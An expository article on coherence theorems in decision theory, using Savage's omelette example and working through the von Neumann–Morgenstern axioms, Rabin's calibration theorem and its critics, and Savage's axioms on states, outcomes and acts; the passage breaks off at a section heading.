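# What utility and probability functions range over in coherence theorems

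## What coherence theorems take as their inputs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that chooses among options, usually a person, though the theory may also fit a family, a company or a nation. In the standard version, expected utility theory, each possible result of an option has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent values that result. An option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its result. According to the theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

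Coherence theorems are one family of answers to why anyone should choose that way. They start from conditions that sound much weaker, such as transitivity (an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A), and they end with utilities, probabilities, or both. But each theorem concerns particular objects. Utilities attach to one kind of object and probabilities to another, or sometimes to the same kind, and many disputes about what the theorems prove come from losing track of which objects each applies to.

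### Representation and dominance

The term "coherence theorem" has no settled definition. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives the general form as a claim that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some specified way, or else the agent suffers some specified penalty. The entry also includes a second class of theorems, which involve no penalty and show that decisions or beliefs with certain properties map onto a certain mathematical structure. These are different claims, so proving one does not prove the other.

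Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) defines a utility function u as representing an agent's preferences if, for any two options A and B, u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. In the expected utility version, the number attached to each option is its expected utility. A representation theorem is a proof that all preferences meeting certain axioms can be described this way. An agent that violates the axioms doesn't fit the description, but it doesn't lose anything as a result.

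The penalty is usually that the agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Arbital gives the example of an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a pineapple slice, the agent pays a penny to switch to onion, then switches for free to mushroom and back to pineapple. It ends up with the slice it started with and one penny less, when it could have kept both. Philosophers call this a money pump, and how much it proves depends on when two outcomes count as the same.

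*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the combined claim that any agent not representable as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. It argues that none of the results writers on AI risk had cited for this claim establishes it. The best-known representation theorems do not mention dominated strategies. Other results do, but they either restrict only the agent's beliefs or assume that the agent can rank all its options. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states a more precise version of the combined claim and argues that this version is false in general.

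The two kinds of claim can be combined. Someone could argue, for each axiom, that violating it leads to dominated strategies, and then use a representation theorem to conclude that an agent that satisfies all the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that the first step is not a theorem, because it depends on assumptions about how the agent behaves when offered a series of trades, and those assumptions can be false.

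### The omelette

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced much of the field's vocabulary with an example about an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954). A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The example became well known enough for the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to name a paper after it, *Savage's Omelet* (1977).

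Savage described the results in words, without assigning them numbers. The utilities in brackets below have been added for the arithmetic.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelette (8) |

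The six cells hold the outcomes. An outcome is whatever a given theorem assigns utility to, and whoever sets up the problem decides what it contains, unless the theorem restricts it. Savage called outcomes "consequences" and explained a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person". His examples include money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God, so the framework doesn't require the agent to be selfish.

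The two columns are states of nature. A state of nature settles everything the agent is uncertain about and does not depend on what the agent does. Savage used "the world" for whatever object the person is concerned with, so a state need not describe the universe. Here the world is one egg. An event is a set of states. With two states there are four events: the egg is good, the egg is rotten, the egg is one or the other (certain), and the empty event (impossible). The distinction between states and events is more useful in larger worlds. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 states, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event containing 12 of them.

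Each row is an act. In Savage's framework, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of nature, so "break into bowl" is the rule that pairs *good* with a six-egg omelette and *rotten* with no omelette. Cracking the egg with the left hand and cracking it with the right hand are the same act if they lead to the same outcome in both columns.

A function's domain is the set of objects it accepts as inputs. The domain of the utility function in the table is the set of six outcomes. The function has no value for "the egg is rotten", because that is an event rather than an outcome. The probability function takes events as its inputs. A probability that is the agent's own degree of belief, rather than one stated in the problem, is usually called a credence.

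Suppose the cook has credence 0.9 that the egg is good. Then:

- Break into bowl: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- Break into saucer: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8
- Throw away: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2

The bowl has the highest value, but only narrowly. If the cook's credence in *good* is p, the values of the bowl, the saucer and the bin are 10p, 7 + 2p and 8 − 2p. The bowl and the saucer tie at p = 7/8, so a cook who is only slightly less confident, at 0.85, should use the saucer (8.7 against 8.5). The saucer stays best down to p = 1/4, and below that the cook should put the egg in the bin unopened.

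The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter here, not just the order of the outcomes. If the utility of the ruined omelette rises from 0 to 5, it is still the worst of the six outcomes, but the bowl now beats the saucer whenever p is above 2/3, so a cook with credence 0.8 switches from saucer to bowl. Doubling every utility and adding 3 changes no choice at any credence. Briggs works through a similar case with an umbrella in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The only changes that never alter a choice are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

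A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. If the egg comes from a crate in which exactly nine eggs in ten are good, then breaking it into the bowl amounts to a lottery that gives a six-egg omelette with probability 0.9 and no omelette with probability 0.1. Unlike the act, which assigns an outcome to each state and contains no probabilities, the lottery gives the probability of each outcome without recording which states lead to it. If eight eggs in ten were good instead, the act would be the same function but the lottery would be different.

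Judging dominance requires less than this. None of the three acts dominates another, because in each pair one act is better if the egg is good and the other is better if it is rotten. Suppose we add a fourth act, breaking the egg into the saucer and then throwing it out whatever its condition. If the egg is good, the cook has a five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash and a wasted egg, worth perhaps 5. If it is rotten, the result is the same as for the ordinary saucer act, worth 7. The ordinary saucer act dominates the fourth because it is better if the egg is good and equal if it is rotten. The cook can see this without any credence about the egg, but must still judge which outcomes are better than which, so a claim of dominance, like an expected utility, presupposes a list of outcomes.

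### Two meanings of "state", and histories

So far "state" has meant what settles the agent's uncertainty. In physics and control theory the word usually means the condition of a system at one moment, or a world-state. At eight o'clock the kitchen contains five eggs in a bowl and one beside it; a minute later it contains six eggs in a bowl, or five in the bowl and one in the bin. The cook's act moves the kitchen from one world-state to another, but it can't change whether the sixth egg is good or rotten, which is the state in the first sense.

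Savage said explicitly that his theory makes no formal reference to time. His examples of what a state of nature can concern include whether an egg is rotten now, four thousand years of noon temperatures in Chicago, and an endless sequence of coin tosses. If someone is uncertain about a snapshot, the possible snapshots can serve as states of nature for that problem, because something counts as a state of nature by the role it plays. Confusingly, Savage also remarked that outcomes might appropriately be called "states of the person", so the word "state" could apply to both the columns of a decision table, which are states of nature, and its cells, which are outcomes.

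A third candidate is the history, the whole course of events from beginning to end. Savage's most ambitious example of a world was the entire past, present and future of the universe, and he considered adopting it once and for all. His main objection was that it is hopelessly vague. Complete histories also conflict with Briggs's requirement that no state rule out any act, because they include what the cook does with the egg. If the cook throws the egg away in a given history, there is no outcome to put in the table cell where that history meets "break into bowl". To use histories as states of nature in a problem about one's own choice, one must remove that choice and everything that depends on it from the histories.

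Histories cause no such trouble when used as outcomes, since the result of pairing an act with a state can be everything that then happens. The choice between histories and snapshots as outcomes matters, as the bottom row of the omelette table shows. In both of its cells the cook has a five-egg omelette and a clean saucer in the cupboard, and a snapshot of the plate is the same. The utilities are 6 and 8, because in one case the cook wasted a good egg. A function gives one value for each input, so no utility function over snapshots of the plate can give both numbers. A snapshot of the whole kitchen might distinguish the two cases if it included the contents of the bin. But if the bin has already been emptied, a cook who still minds the waste has preferences about the past, and the outcomes have to include some of it.

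The person building the model thus decides how much to put into an outcome, and this choice affects other parts of the table. Discussing a version of the omelette problem in the lecture slides *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, Briggs points out that outcomes like "no omelette" leave out much that the cook may care about, such as what else is in the fridge and whether the washing-up liquid is running low. Adding these details to the outcomes means adding states that determine them. Since acts are functions from states to outcomes, the set of acts changes too.

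Savage handled two objections in this way. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, there are four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If the cook also has to consider what to do after a disaster, "break into bowl" splits into several acts, including "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". An act of this sort is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, and Savage treated the choice of a policy as a single decision. In the limiting case, the agent chooses once, now, among plans for the rest of its life. Savage called this task "utterly ridiculous" for a human being but still thought it was the right subject for the theory.

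### From preferences back to numbers

The omelette calculation derived a ranking of acts from utilities and credences. Representation theorems start with the ranking and derive utilities and credences that fit it, but a short ranking fits too many different sets of numbers. The cook with credence 0.9 and the utilities in the table prefers the bowl to the saucer and the saucer to the bin. A cook with credence 0.8 who puts the ruined omelette at 5 has the same ranking, since the values are then 9.0, 8.6 and 6.4. To pin the numbers down, a theorem has to assume preferences over a far larger set of options, including some that no cook could ever carry out. Even then, Briggs cautions, being representable by a credence and a utility function is not the same as having them, because other descriptions, with other rules of choice, may fit the same preferences.

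Coherence theorems differ in what they take as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries, whose probabilities are given, and derived only utility. Savage distinguished states, outcomes and acts, and derived both probability and utility from preferences over acts. In Jeffrey's theory, probability and utility both range over the same set of propositions. Abraham Wald's theorem on statistical decisions assumes utilities and derives probabilities. The questions to ask about any such theorem, or any argument that relies on one, are what has utility, what has probability, and which of the two, if either, the theorem takes as given.

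## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: lotteries over any set of outcomes

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed their theory of utility to study games. When a player picks moves at random, the opponent faces a lottery, so a theory of how to play must include a way to value lotteries. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if it assigned each outcome a utility and maximised expected utility.

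### The four axioms

Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with probability 1. The axioms are:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes M at least as much as L, and N at least as much as M, likes N at least as much as L.
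3. Continuity: if the agent prefers N to M and M to L, there is a probability p at which it is indifferent between M and the lottery pN + (1 − p)L.
4. Independence: for any lottery N and any probability p above zero, the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when it likes pL + (1 − p)N at least as much as pM + (1 − p)N.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. This is a representation theorem, so it includes no penalty for violating an axiom.

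Completeness is a strong assumption because it covers every pair of lotteries, including ones that nobody will ever offer. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is acceptable. Suppose a cook would refuse any risk of poisoning a guest, however small, for a six-egg omelette instead of a five-egg one. Then no probability p makes the cook indifferent between the five-egg omelette and a gamble between the six-egg omelette and a poisoned guest, so the theorem doesn't apply.

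The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss in which the cook gets either L or M on heads and N on tails. Since the cook gets N on tails either way, N should make no difference to whether the cook prefers L or M on heads. Many people's choices violate independence. The best-known examples come from choice problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais, though whether those choices violate independence depends partly on what an outcome includes.

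### Building the utility scale

The proof constructs the utilities, starting with the best and worst outcomes. Of the six outcomes in the earlier table, the best is a six-egg omelette and the worst is no omelette and five ruined eggs. We give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that Celsius assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water.

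A five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is one of the outcomes between the best and the worst. Suppose the cook can have this outcome for certain or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The cook takes the lottery at p = 0.99 and the certain omelette at p = 0.1. Continuity guarantees a value of p in between at which the cook is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, the outcome's utility is 0.7. Three more questions of the same kind give the utilities of the remaining outcomes. If the answers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the result is the earlier table divided by ten.

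The rest of the proof uses independence twice. First, it uses independence to show that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Suppose one lottery gives the best outcome with probability 0.8, another gives it with probability 0.7, and both otherwise give the worst outcome. They share a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, which goes to the best outcome in the first lottery and to the worst in the second. By independence, the shared part doesn't affect the cook's preference, so the cook prefers the first lottery. It follows that, for each outcome, there is only one probability of the best outcome at which the cook is indifferent between that outcome and the lottery.

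The second use is substitution. Suppose the sixth egg comes from the crate in which exactly nine eggs in ten are good. Breaking it into the saucer gives a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash with probability 0.9, and a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash with probability 0.1. The cook is indifferent between the second outcome and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. By independence, the cook is also indifferent between the saucer lottery and the same lottery with that gamble in place of the second outcome. The first outcome can likewise be replaced by a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the best outcome and a 0.1 chance of the worst. After both replacements, the lottery contains only the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88.

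Breaking the egg into the bowl already gives the best outcome with probability 0.9 and the worst with probability 0.1. The cook prefers the bowl because 0.90 is a better chance than 0.88. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much as the lottery. Multiplying 0.90 and 0.88 by ten gives the 9.0 and 8.8 of the earlier calculation.

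Without independence, a cook might accept the 0.7 gamble as a fair replacement for the five-egg omelette when the omelette is certain, but not when it is a one-in-ten possibility inside another lottery. The value of an outcome would then depend on what else was in the lottery, so expected utility with one fixed number per outcome could not represent the cook's preferences.

The construction also assumes that a lottery over lotteries is the same as the single lottery found by multiplying out the probabilities. If an agent enjoys suspense and prefers two coin tosses to one with the same overall odds, the framework can't represent that preference unless the suspense is part of the outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this, and thought that a separate utility of gambling led to contradictions within their framework. They also remarked that they had practically defined utility as "that thing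 for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The number 0.7 represents which gambles the cook would accept in place of an omelette. It doesn't measure how much the cook enjoys the omelette, and a second cook with the same number may enjoy it far more or far less.

### The probabilities are part of the problem

This calculation depends on the crate having exactly nine good eggs in ten. If the cook has no idea where the egg came from, "break it into the bowl" isn't a lottery, and the axioms don't cover it until someone supplies a probability. Two cooks who disagree about the egg can both satisfy every axiom, because the theorem takes probabilities as given and doesn't derive a credence for either of them.

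A similar set-up can yield credences, but it takes extra assumptions. We could offer the cook a choice between a ticket that pays $100 if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, and a spin of a wheel that pays $100 with a stated probability. We then adjust the wheel until the cook is indifferent. If this happens at 0.9, we can conclude that the cook has credence 0.9 that the egg is good only if the cook accepts the wheel's stated odds as correct and values $100 equally whether the egg is good or rotten. Neither assumption is among the four axioms.

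Stated probabilities also weaken arguments that an agent loses money by violating independence. Typically, the agent in these arguments pays to exchange one lottery for another and then pays to change back. If both sides of the trade agree about the odds, the agent has wasted its money. But if the agent thinks the exchange itself changed the odds, it may regard both payments as sensible, and whether it has lost anything depends on whose probabilities are right. Traders similarly distinguish arbitrage, which earns money however events turn out, from "statistical arbitrage", which earns money only if the trader's model is correct.

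### The outcomes can be anything

The proof doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, so the six outcomes could have been sums of money, snapshots of a kitchen, or complete histories of the universe. The modeller can choose any finite list of n outcomes. The agent's answers to n − 2 questions about its points of indifference, together with the axioms, then determine its preferences among all lotteries over those outcomes.

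Cox and Sadiraj (2006) point out in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already made clear in their standard 1957 textbook that the axioms leave the prizes unspecified. The prizes could be a person's total wealth, the income from a single gamble, or bundles of goods. Cox and Sadiraj treat expected utility theory as the family of all models based on the axioms, where each choice of prizes gives a different model.

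With money, the choice is easy to overlook. Suppose someone with $1,000 in savings refuses to stake it all on a 20% chance of $10,000. On average the gamble pays $2,000, twice the stake. But if having nothing has utility 0 and having $10,000 has utility 1, the refusal only means that having $1,000 has a utility of at least 0.2. Daniel Bernoulli gave this kind of explanation in 1738, arguing that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The graph of utility against money is then concave, meaning it bends downwards. In expected utility theory, this is the standard account of risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

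"Having $1,000" and "gaining $1,000" are different outcomes. If someone with $50,000 in the bank wins $1,000, a utility function could take as its input either the $1,000 gain or the resulting total of $51,000. A dispute that began in 2000 concerned this difference.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin asked what slight caution about modest bets implies about large ones. Many people would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If an agent would refuse it at every level of wealth, and maximises expected utility with a concave utility function over final wealth, it must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, even a billion dollars.

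Cox and Sadiraj give a short derivation of a slightly weaker result. Let w be the agent's wealth and u′(w) its marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with an extra dollar. Refusing the bet means that the gain is worth no more than the loss:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because u is concave, each of the 110 dollars gained is worth at least as much as a further dollar at w + 110. The left side is therefore at least 110 × u′(w + 110). Each of the 100 dollars lost is worth at most as much as a dollar at w − 100, so the right side is at most 100 × u′(w − 100). Together these give

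u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100)

The two wealth levels are $210 apart. Because the agent refuses the bet at every wealth level, the same inequality holds throughout, and marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh with every additional $210.

The fall of one eleventh compounds with each further $210. If the agent's present marginal utility is 1, the next $210 is worth at most 210, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, the third $210 at most 210 × (10/11)², and so on. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … sums to 11, so all the dollars the agent could ever gain are together worth at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 times its present marginal utility.

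The first $210 lost lowers utility by at least 210, the second by at least 210 × 1.1, and the third by at least 210 × 1.21. After seven such losses, the total drop is at least about 1,992. After eight, or $1,680, it is at least about 2,401, which is more than the 2,310 that is the most any prize can add. The agent must therefore refuse any even-odds bet that risks $1,680, however large the prize.

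Rabin's figure of $1,000 requires a tighter bound. The derivation above loses some precision by comparing marginal utilities at the two ends of each $210 stretch. Let r be the utility the agent would lose with its last $100. Since the agent refuses the bet, the next $110 adds at most r. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the previous one, so all possible gains together add at most 11r. The first two losses of $100 each remove at least r, the next two at least 1.1r each, and this minimum keeps growing by a factor of 1.1 every two losses. The lower bound for nine losses is 10.7r, just short of 11r, but ten losses remove at least 12.2r. The agent therefore refuses any even-odds bet that risks $1,000, however large the possible gain.

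A billionaire may well accept the small bet, but the problem arises even if the agent refuses it only over a limited range of wealth. Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, gives a version with a smaller bet, to lose $10 or gain $11, which the agent refuses at every wealth from $0 to $4,000. With $3,000, this agent must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $64,000. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, calculates that refusing the $10 bet throughout a range of $2,100 makes the marginal utility of a dollar at the top less than a ten-thousandth of what it is at the bottom, although $2,100 changes nobody's circumstances that much.

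### Final wealth or income

Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler wrote in 2001 that results like these "establish the implausibility of expected utility theory". Cox and Sadiraj reply that the results refute only one expected utility model, the one whose outcomes are levels of final wealth.

Suppose instead that the outcomes are changes in wealth. Wealth is then not an input to the utility function, so refusing the $100 bet at every level of wealth places only one constraint on the function, relating the utilities of −100, 0 and +110. The earlier calculation can't be carried out, because it relied on moving from one level of wealth to the next.

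In Cox and Sadiraj's example, an agent's utility for an income of y dollars is y^0.9 when y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 when y is less than 1, including when y is negative. The function is concave and has no kink. The agent will risk $100 at even odds only if it could gain about $149 or more, so it refuses the bet for $110 however rich it is. Its choices at larger stakes are cautious but not absurd, since at the same odds it will risk $1,680 to gain $3,412, and $10,000 to gain $24,760.

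The rich and the poor often treat risks differently, which a model that ignores wealth can't represent. Cox and Sadiraj therefore offer another model, in which each outcome is a pair, initial wealth and income, and the two enter the utility function separately. Wealth can then affect the agent's attitude to risk, but the calibration result still doesn't apply. One such model produces almost the same choices about the $100 and $1,680 bets. All three models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for their own sets of outcomes.

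Rubinstein reached a similar conclusion in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, his comments on a lecture that Rabin gave in 2001. He says that the axioms don't require the prizes to be final wealth. The calibration argument needs a further assumption, that the agent has one ranking of final wealth levels and derives its attitude to every gain and loss from it. Under this assumption, someone with $1,000 who considers the $10 bet is choosing between having $1,000 and an even chance of $990 or $1,011. A real person might refuse the bet when it is presented as a loss of $10 or a gain of $11. But if the same person had nothing and could choose between $1,000 and an even chance of $990 or $1,011, they might think the difference too small to worry about and choose the gamble for its higher average.

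This reply is right about what the theorem establishes. Rabin refuted the combination of expected utility, concavity, final wealth as the outcome, and a habit of refusing small bets. Anyone who wants to keep expected utility and the habit of refusing small bets can give up final wealth as the outcome.

### What Rabin's side gets right

Much of economics does assume that utility applies to final wealth, though. Rubinstein calls this the practice of most economists and complains that textbooks speak of utility from "money" without saying whether they mean a stock or a flow. Auction theorists, however, usually apply utility to income, and Cox and Sadiraj show that standard formulas for how risk-averse bidders should bid no longer describe an equilibrium if utility is applied to final wealth instead. Still, if most applications of expected utility theory assume final wealth, a refutation of the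 final-wealth model is serious even if it doesn't refute the axioms.

Wakker goes further and denies that utility of income belongs to expected utility theory. In the classical model, initial wealth is constant, so one can leave it out of the notation and write utilities for gains and losses as shorthand for utilities of final wealth. In the income model, the reference point from which the agent counts gains and losses moves from one choice to another. This movement is central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed as a rival to expected utility. With a moving reference point, an agent can be risk averse while its utility function is convex on each side of that point, which is impossible in the classical model.

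So the two sides largely agree about why people refuse small bets. Rabin suggested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. An agent that weighs each dollar lost more than 1.1 times as heavily as a dollar gained will refuse the bet at any wealth, with no consequences for large gains. The two sides still disagree about whether this explanation is a version of expected utility or a departure from it.

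Wakker answers the argument that the axioms allow any prizes by pointing out that they would also allow dollars in the left hand to be different prizes from dollars in the right hand, or the value of a dollar to depend on whether the minute is odd or even. An economist should care about this, even if a mathematician may not. It is a fair warning about how little the axioms alone restrict the choice of prizes. But the axioms hold equally well for final wealth and for the alternatives, so the reason for preferring final wealth has to come from somewhere else.

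One source is that the same money can be described in two ways. Rubinstein describes an agent that would prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a certain $1,000 if it had nothing, but refuses to risk $10 to win $11 once it has $1,000. If the gamble takes place in two stages, the agent first receives $1,000 and then has a last chance to decline the $10 bet. Its preferences at the two levels of wealth conflict, and the model doesn't determine whether it sticks to its original choice.

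Putting the Cox and Sadiraj function into a case of this kind shows how costly the conflict can be:

- The agent has a claim to $1,000. Someone offers to exchange it for an even chance of $900 or $1,110. Taken as income from the whole transaction, that gamble is worth about $1,004 to the agent, so it pays a $4 fee and accepts.
- The gamble pays out in two steps. The agent receives $996, and a coin toss will then take away $100 or add $110.
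- With the $996 in its pocket, the agent counts from there. It now faces the bet that it always refuses, and would pay up to about $11.86 to get out of it. It pays $11.

The agent ends up with $985 for certain, when it could have had $1,000 for certain by doing nothing. An agent that applied the same concave utility to final wealth would have the same preference between the gamble and the $1,000 before and after the first payment. The income agent satisfies all four axioms at each step, with changes in wealth as outcomes, and still follows a dominated strategy. It might avoid the loss by foreseeing the second step and declining the first, or by continuing to measure changes from its original position. But these are further assumptions about how the agent handles a sequence of choices and where it sets its reference point. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that their two-part model doesn't rule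 out such anomalies, and leave money pumps outside the scope of their paper.

The dependence on description also makes the theory hard to apply. Wakker notes that reference dependence is too general to yield predictions without an account of where the reference point lies and what moves it. An auction model can assume that bidders measure gains and losses from what they had just before the auction. Many other situations have no such obvious reference point, and a change of wording can be enough to change which one people use.

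### An apple now

Rubinstein constructs a parallel case in which a small preference about time, rather than money, leads to an absurd large one. Adam can eat up to two apples a day and is impatient. If he has no apple today, he would give up two of tomorrow's apples to get one now, and if he has one today, he would give up one of tomorrow's to get a second. Adam's outcomes are complete schedules of how many apples he eats on each date, and his preferences over these schedules don't depend on when he chooses.

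Suppose he is due one apple tomorrow and one the day after. He would move the later apple forward to have two tomorrow, then exchange both for a single apple today. By repeating such exchanges, he would also give up an apple a day for four days, starting in two days, for one apple today. Each extra day of delay doubles the number of apples he would give up. After a delay of 17 days, he prefers one apple now to an apple a day for 2¹⁷ days, or 131,072 days, which is about 359 years. Since he expects to live no more than 120 years, he would trade an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for a single apple now.

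As before, Adam can avoid this by redefining the outcomes. If he counts days from the present, "an apple tomorrow" is a different outcome from "an apple on 14 April", and his impatience about tomorrow need not carry over to distant dates. But this change also creates a problem. Rubinstein imagines an Adam who looks only two days ahead and likes to postpone a pleasure by a day. Whenever he is about to eat his apple, Eve offers to take it and give him an additional one tomorrow. He accepts every time and never eats. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd conclusions when applied far outside its intended setting, and he advises choosing consequences more carefully.

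### Calibration against other theories

Changing the outcomes from wealth to income blocks Rabin's argument, but not every argument like it. Cox and Sadiraj prove a more general result about gambles in which every payoff is positive. They assume a different pattern of caution: for every amount x above some minimum, the agent would rather have x for certain than a gamble between slightly less and slightly more. This restricts utility along the whole range of incomes, so the compounding occurs again. The result also affects prospect theory, which replaces probabilities with different weights.

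| Theory | For every x above the minimum, the agent prefers a certain x to | The agent must then prefer a certain $6,000 to |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of wealth or income | 50% x − $100, 50% x + $110 | 50% $4,000, 50% any amount |
| Prospect theory | 50% x − $75, 50% x + $110 | 50% $4,000, 50% any amount |
| Prospect theory | 36% x − $100, 64% x + $110 | 36% $4,000, 64% any amount |

This result doesn't apply to the income function described earlier, because an agent with that function takes the gamble when x is large enough, which violates the premise. Cox and Sadiraj conclude that calibration either has no general implication for expected utility theory or is a problem for every theory in which utility is a concave function of positive payoffs.

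Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general theories that drop expected utility. Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory leaves the value of money unadjusted and explains caution entirely through the weighting of probabilities. Sadiraj, in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion*, finds a matching problem with this approach. If distorted probabilities have to explain caution about small risks, the distortions can become so extreme that they imply paradoxical caution elsewhere.

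How much these results count against a theory depends on whether people make the choices in the premise. Wakker defends prospect theory on this ground. People commonly refuse to risk losing $10 to win $11, whatever their wealth, so Rabin's premise is plausible. It is much less plausible that someone would always take x for certain over an even chance of x − $75 or x + $110, even when x is several thousand dollars. With the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments, prospect theory predicts that people accept that gamble once x reaches $175. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether their premise is true of anyone.

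## Savage: separate sets of states, outcomes and acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only when the odds are stated, which is rare outside gambling. Savage wanted a theory that works without them. His theorem starts with an agent's preferences among acts and derives a credence for every event and a utility for every outcome.

Savage's theorem uses the same framework as the omelette table, but the agent must rank every possible act, meaning every function from states of nature to outcomes. The omelette problem has two states and six outcomes, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible acts, and the table lists three of them.

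If the agent's preferences among all these acts satisfy Savage's seven axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over events, and a utility function u over outcomes, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. As before, the preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit.

### The axioms

The ordering axiom requires preferences over acts, rather than lotteries, to be complete and transitive. Savage considered letting an agent leave some pairs of acts unranked, to allow for indecision, but he guessed that this approach would be unproductive.

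The best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. Savage's example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

This informal version refers to what the businessman would do if he knew something, so it would need further axioms about knowledge. Savage's formal version refers only to acts. If two acts have the same outcomes in every state outside some event, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are. Suppose a friend makes the cook two offers. One gives pancakes if the egg is good, the other gives waffles if it is good, and both give toast if it is rotten. If the cook prefers the pancake offer, the cook must still prefer it when porridge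 replaces toast in both offers. This condition does for events what independence does for lotteries. It also gives a meaning to "prefers pancakes to waffles, given that the egg is good", because the preference between the offers doesn't depend on what they both give if the egg is rotten.

Two more axioms separate tastes from beliefs. One requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order given any event that it doesn't treat as virtually impossible. Savage tested this axiom with the example of a person who, before a picnic, has enough money for a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. This person prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic won't be near water. If the outcomes are "has a bathing suit" and "has a racket", the axiom fails. Savage replied that buying the racket is an act, and that its real outcomes are experiences such as sitting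 on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

This reply restricts what can count as an outcome, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not. In Savage's theory, the modeller has to describe outcomes fully enough that learning about the state doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

The other axiom of the pair requires that if an agent would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, the agent has the same preference between the events for every prize. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow to win a dollar must also prefer to bet on rain to win a penny. Savage admitted that people might think harder when the prize is a dollar, and set this aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

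The other three axioms are more technical:

- The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- If the agent prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states into a finite number of events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse the preference. This requires infinitely many states, so the theorem applies to the omelette problem only after we add something like an endless series of coin tosses.
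- If an agent likes an act no better than any of the outcomes that a second act might give, it likes the first act no better than the second. The same holds in reverse. This axiom extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Together the axioms imply that utility is bounded, so the utilities of better and better outcomes cannot grow without limit. Savage did not know this in 1954. He reported in the later edition that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had since discovered it, to his surprise.

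### Which egg to bet on

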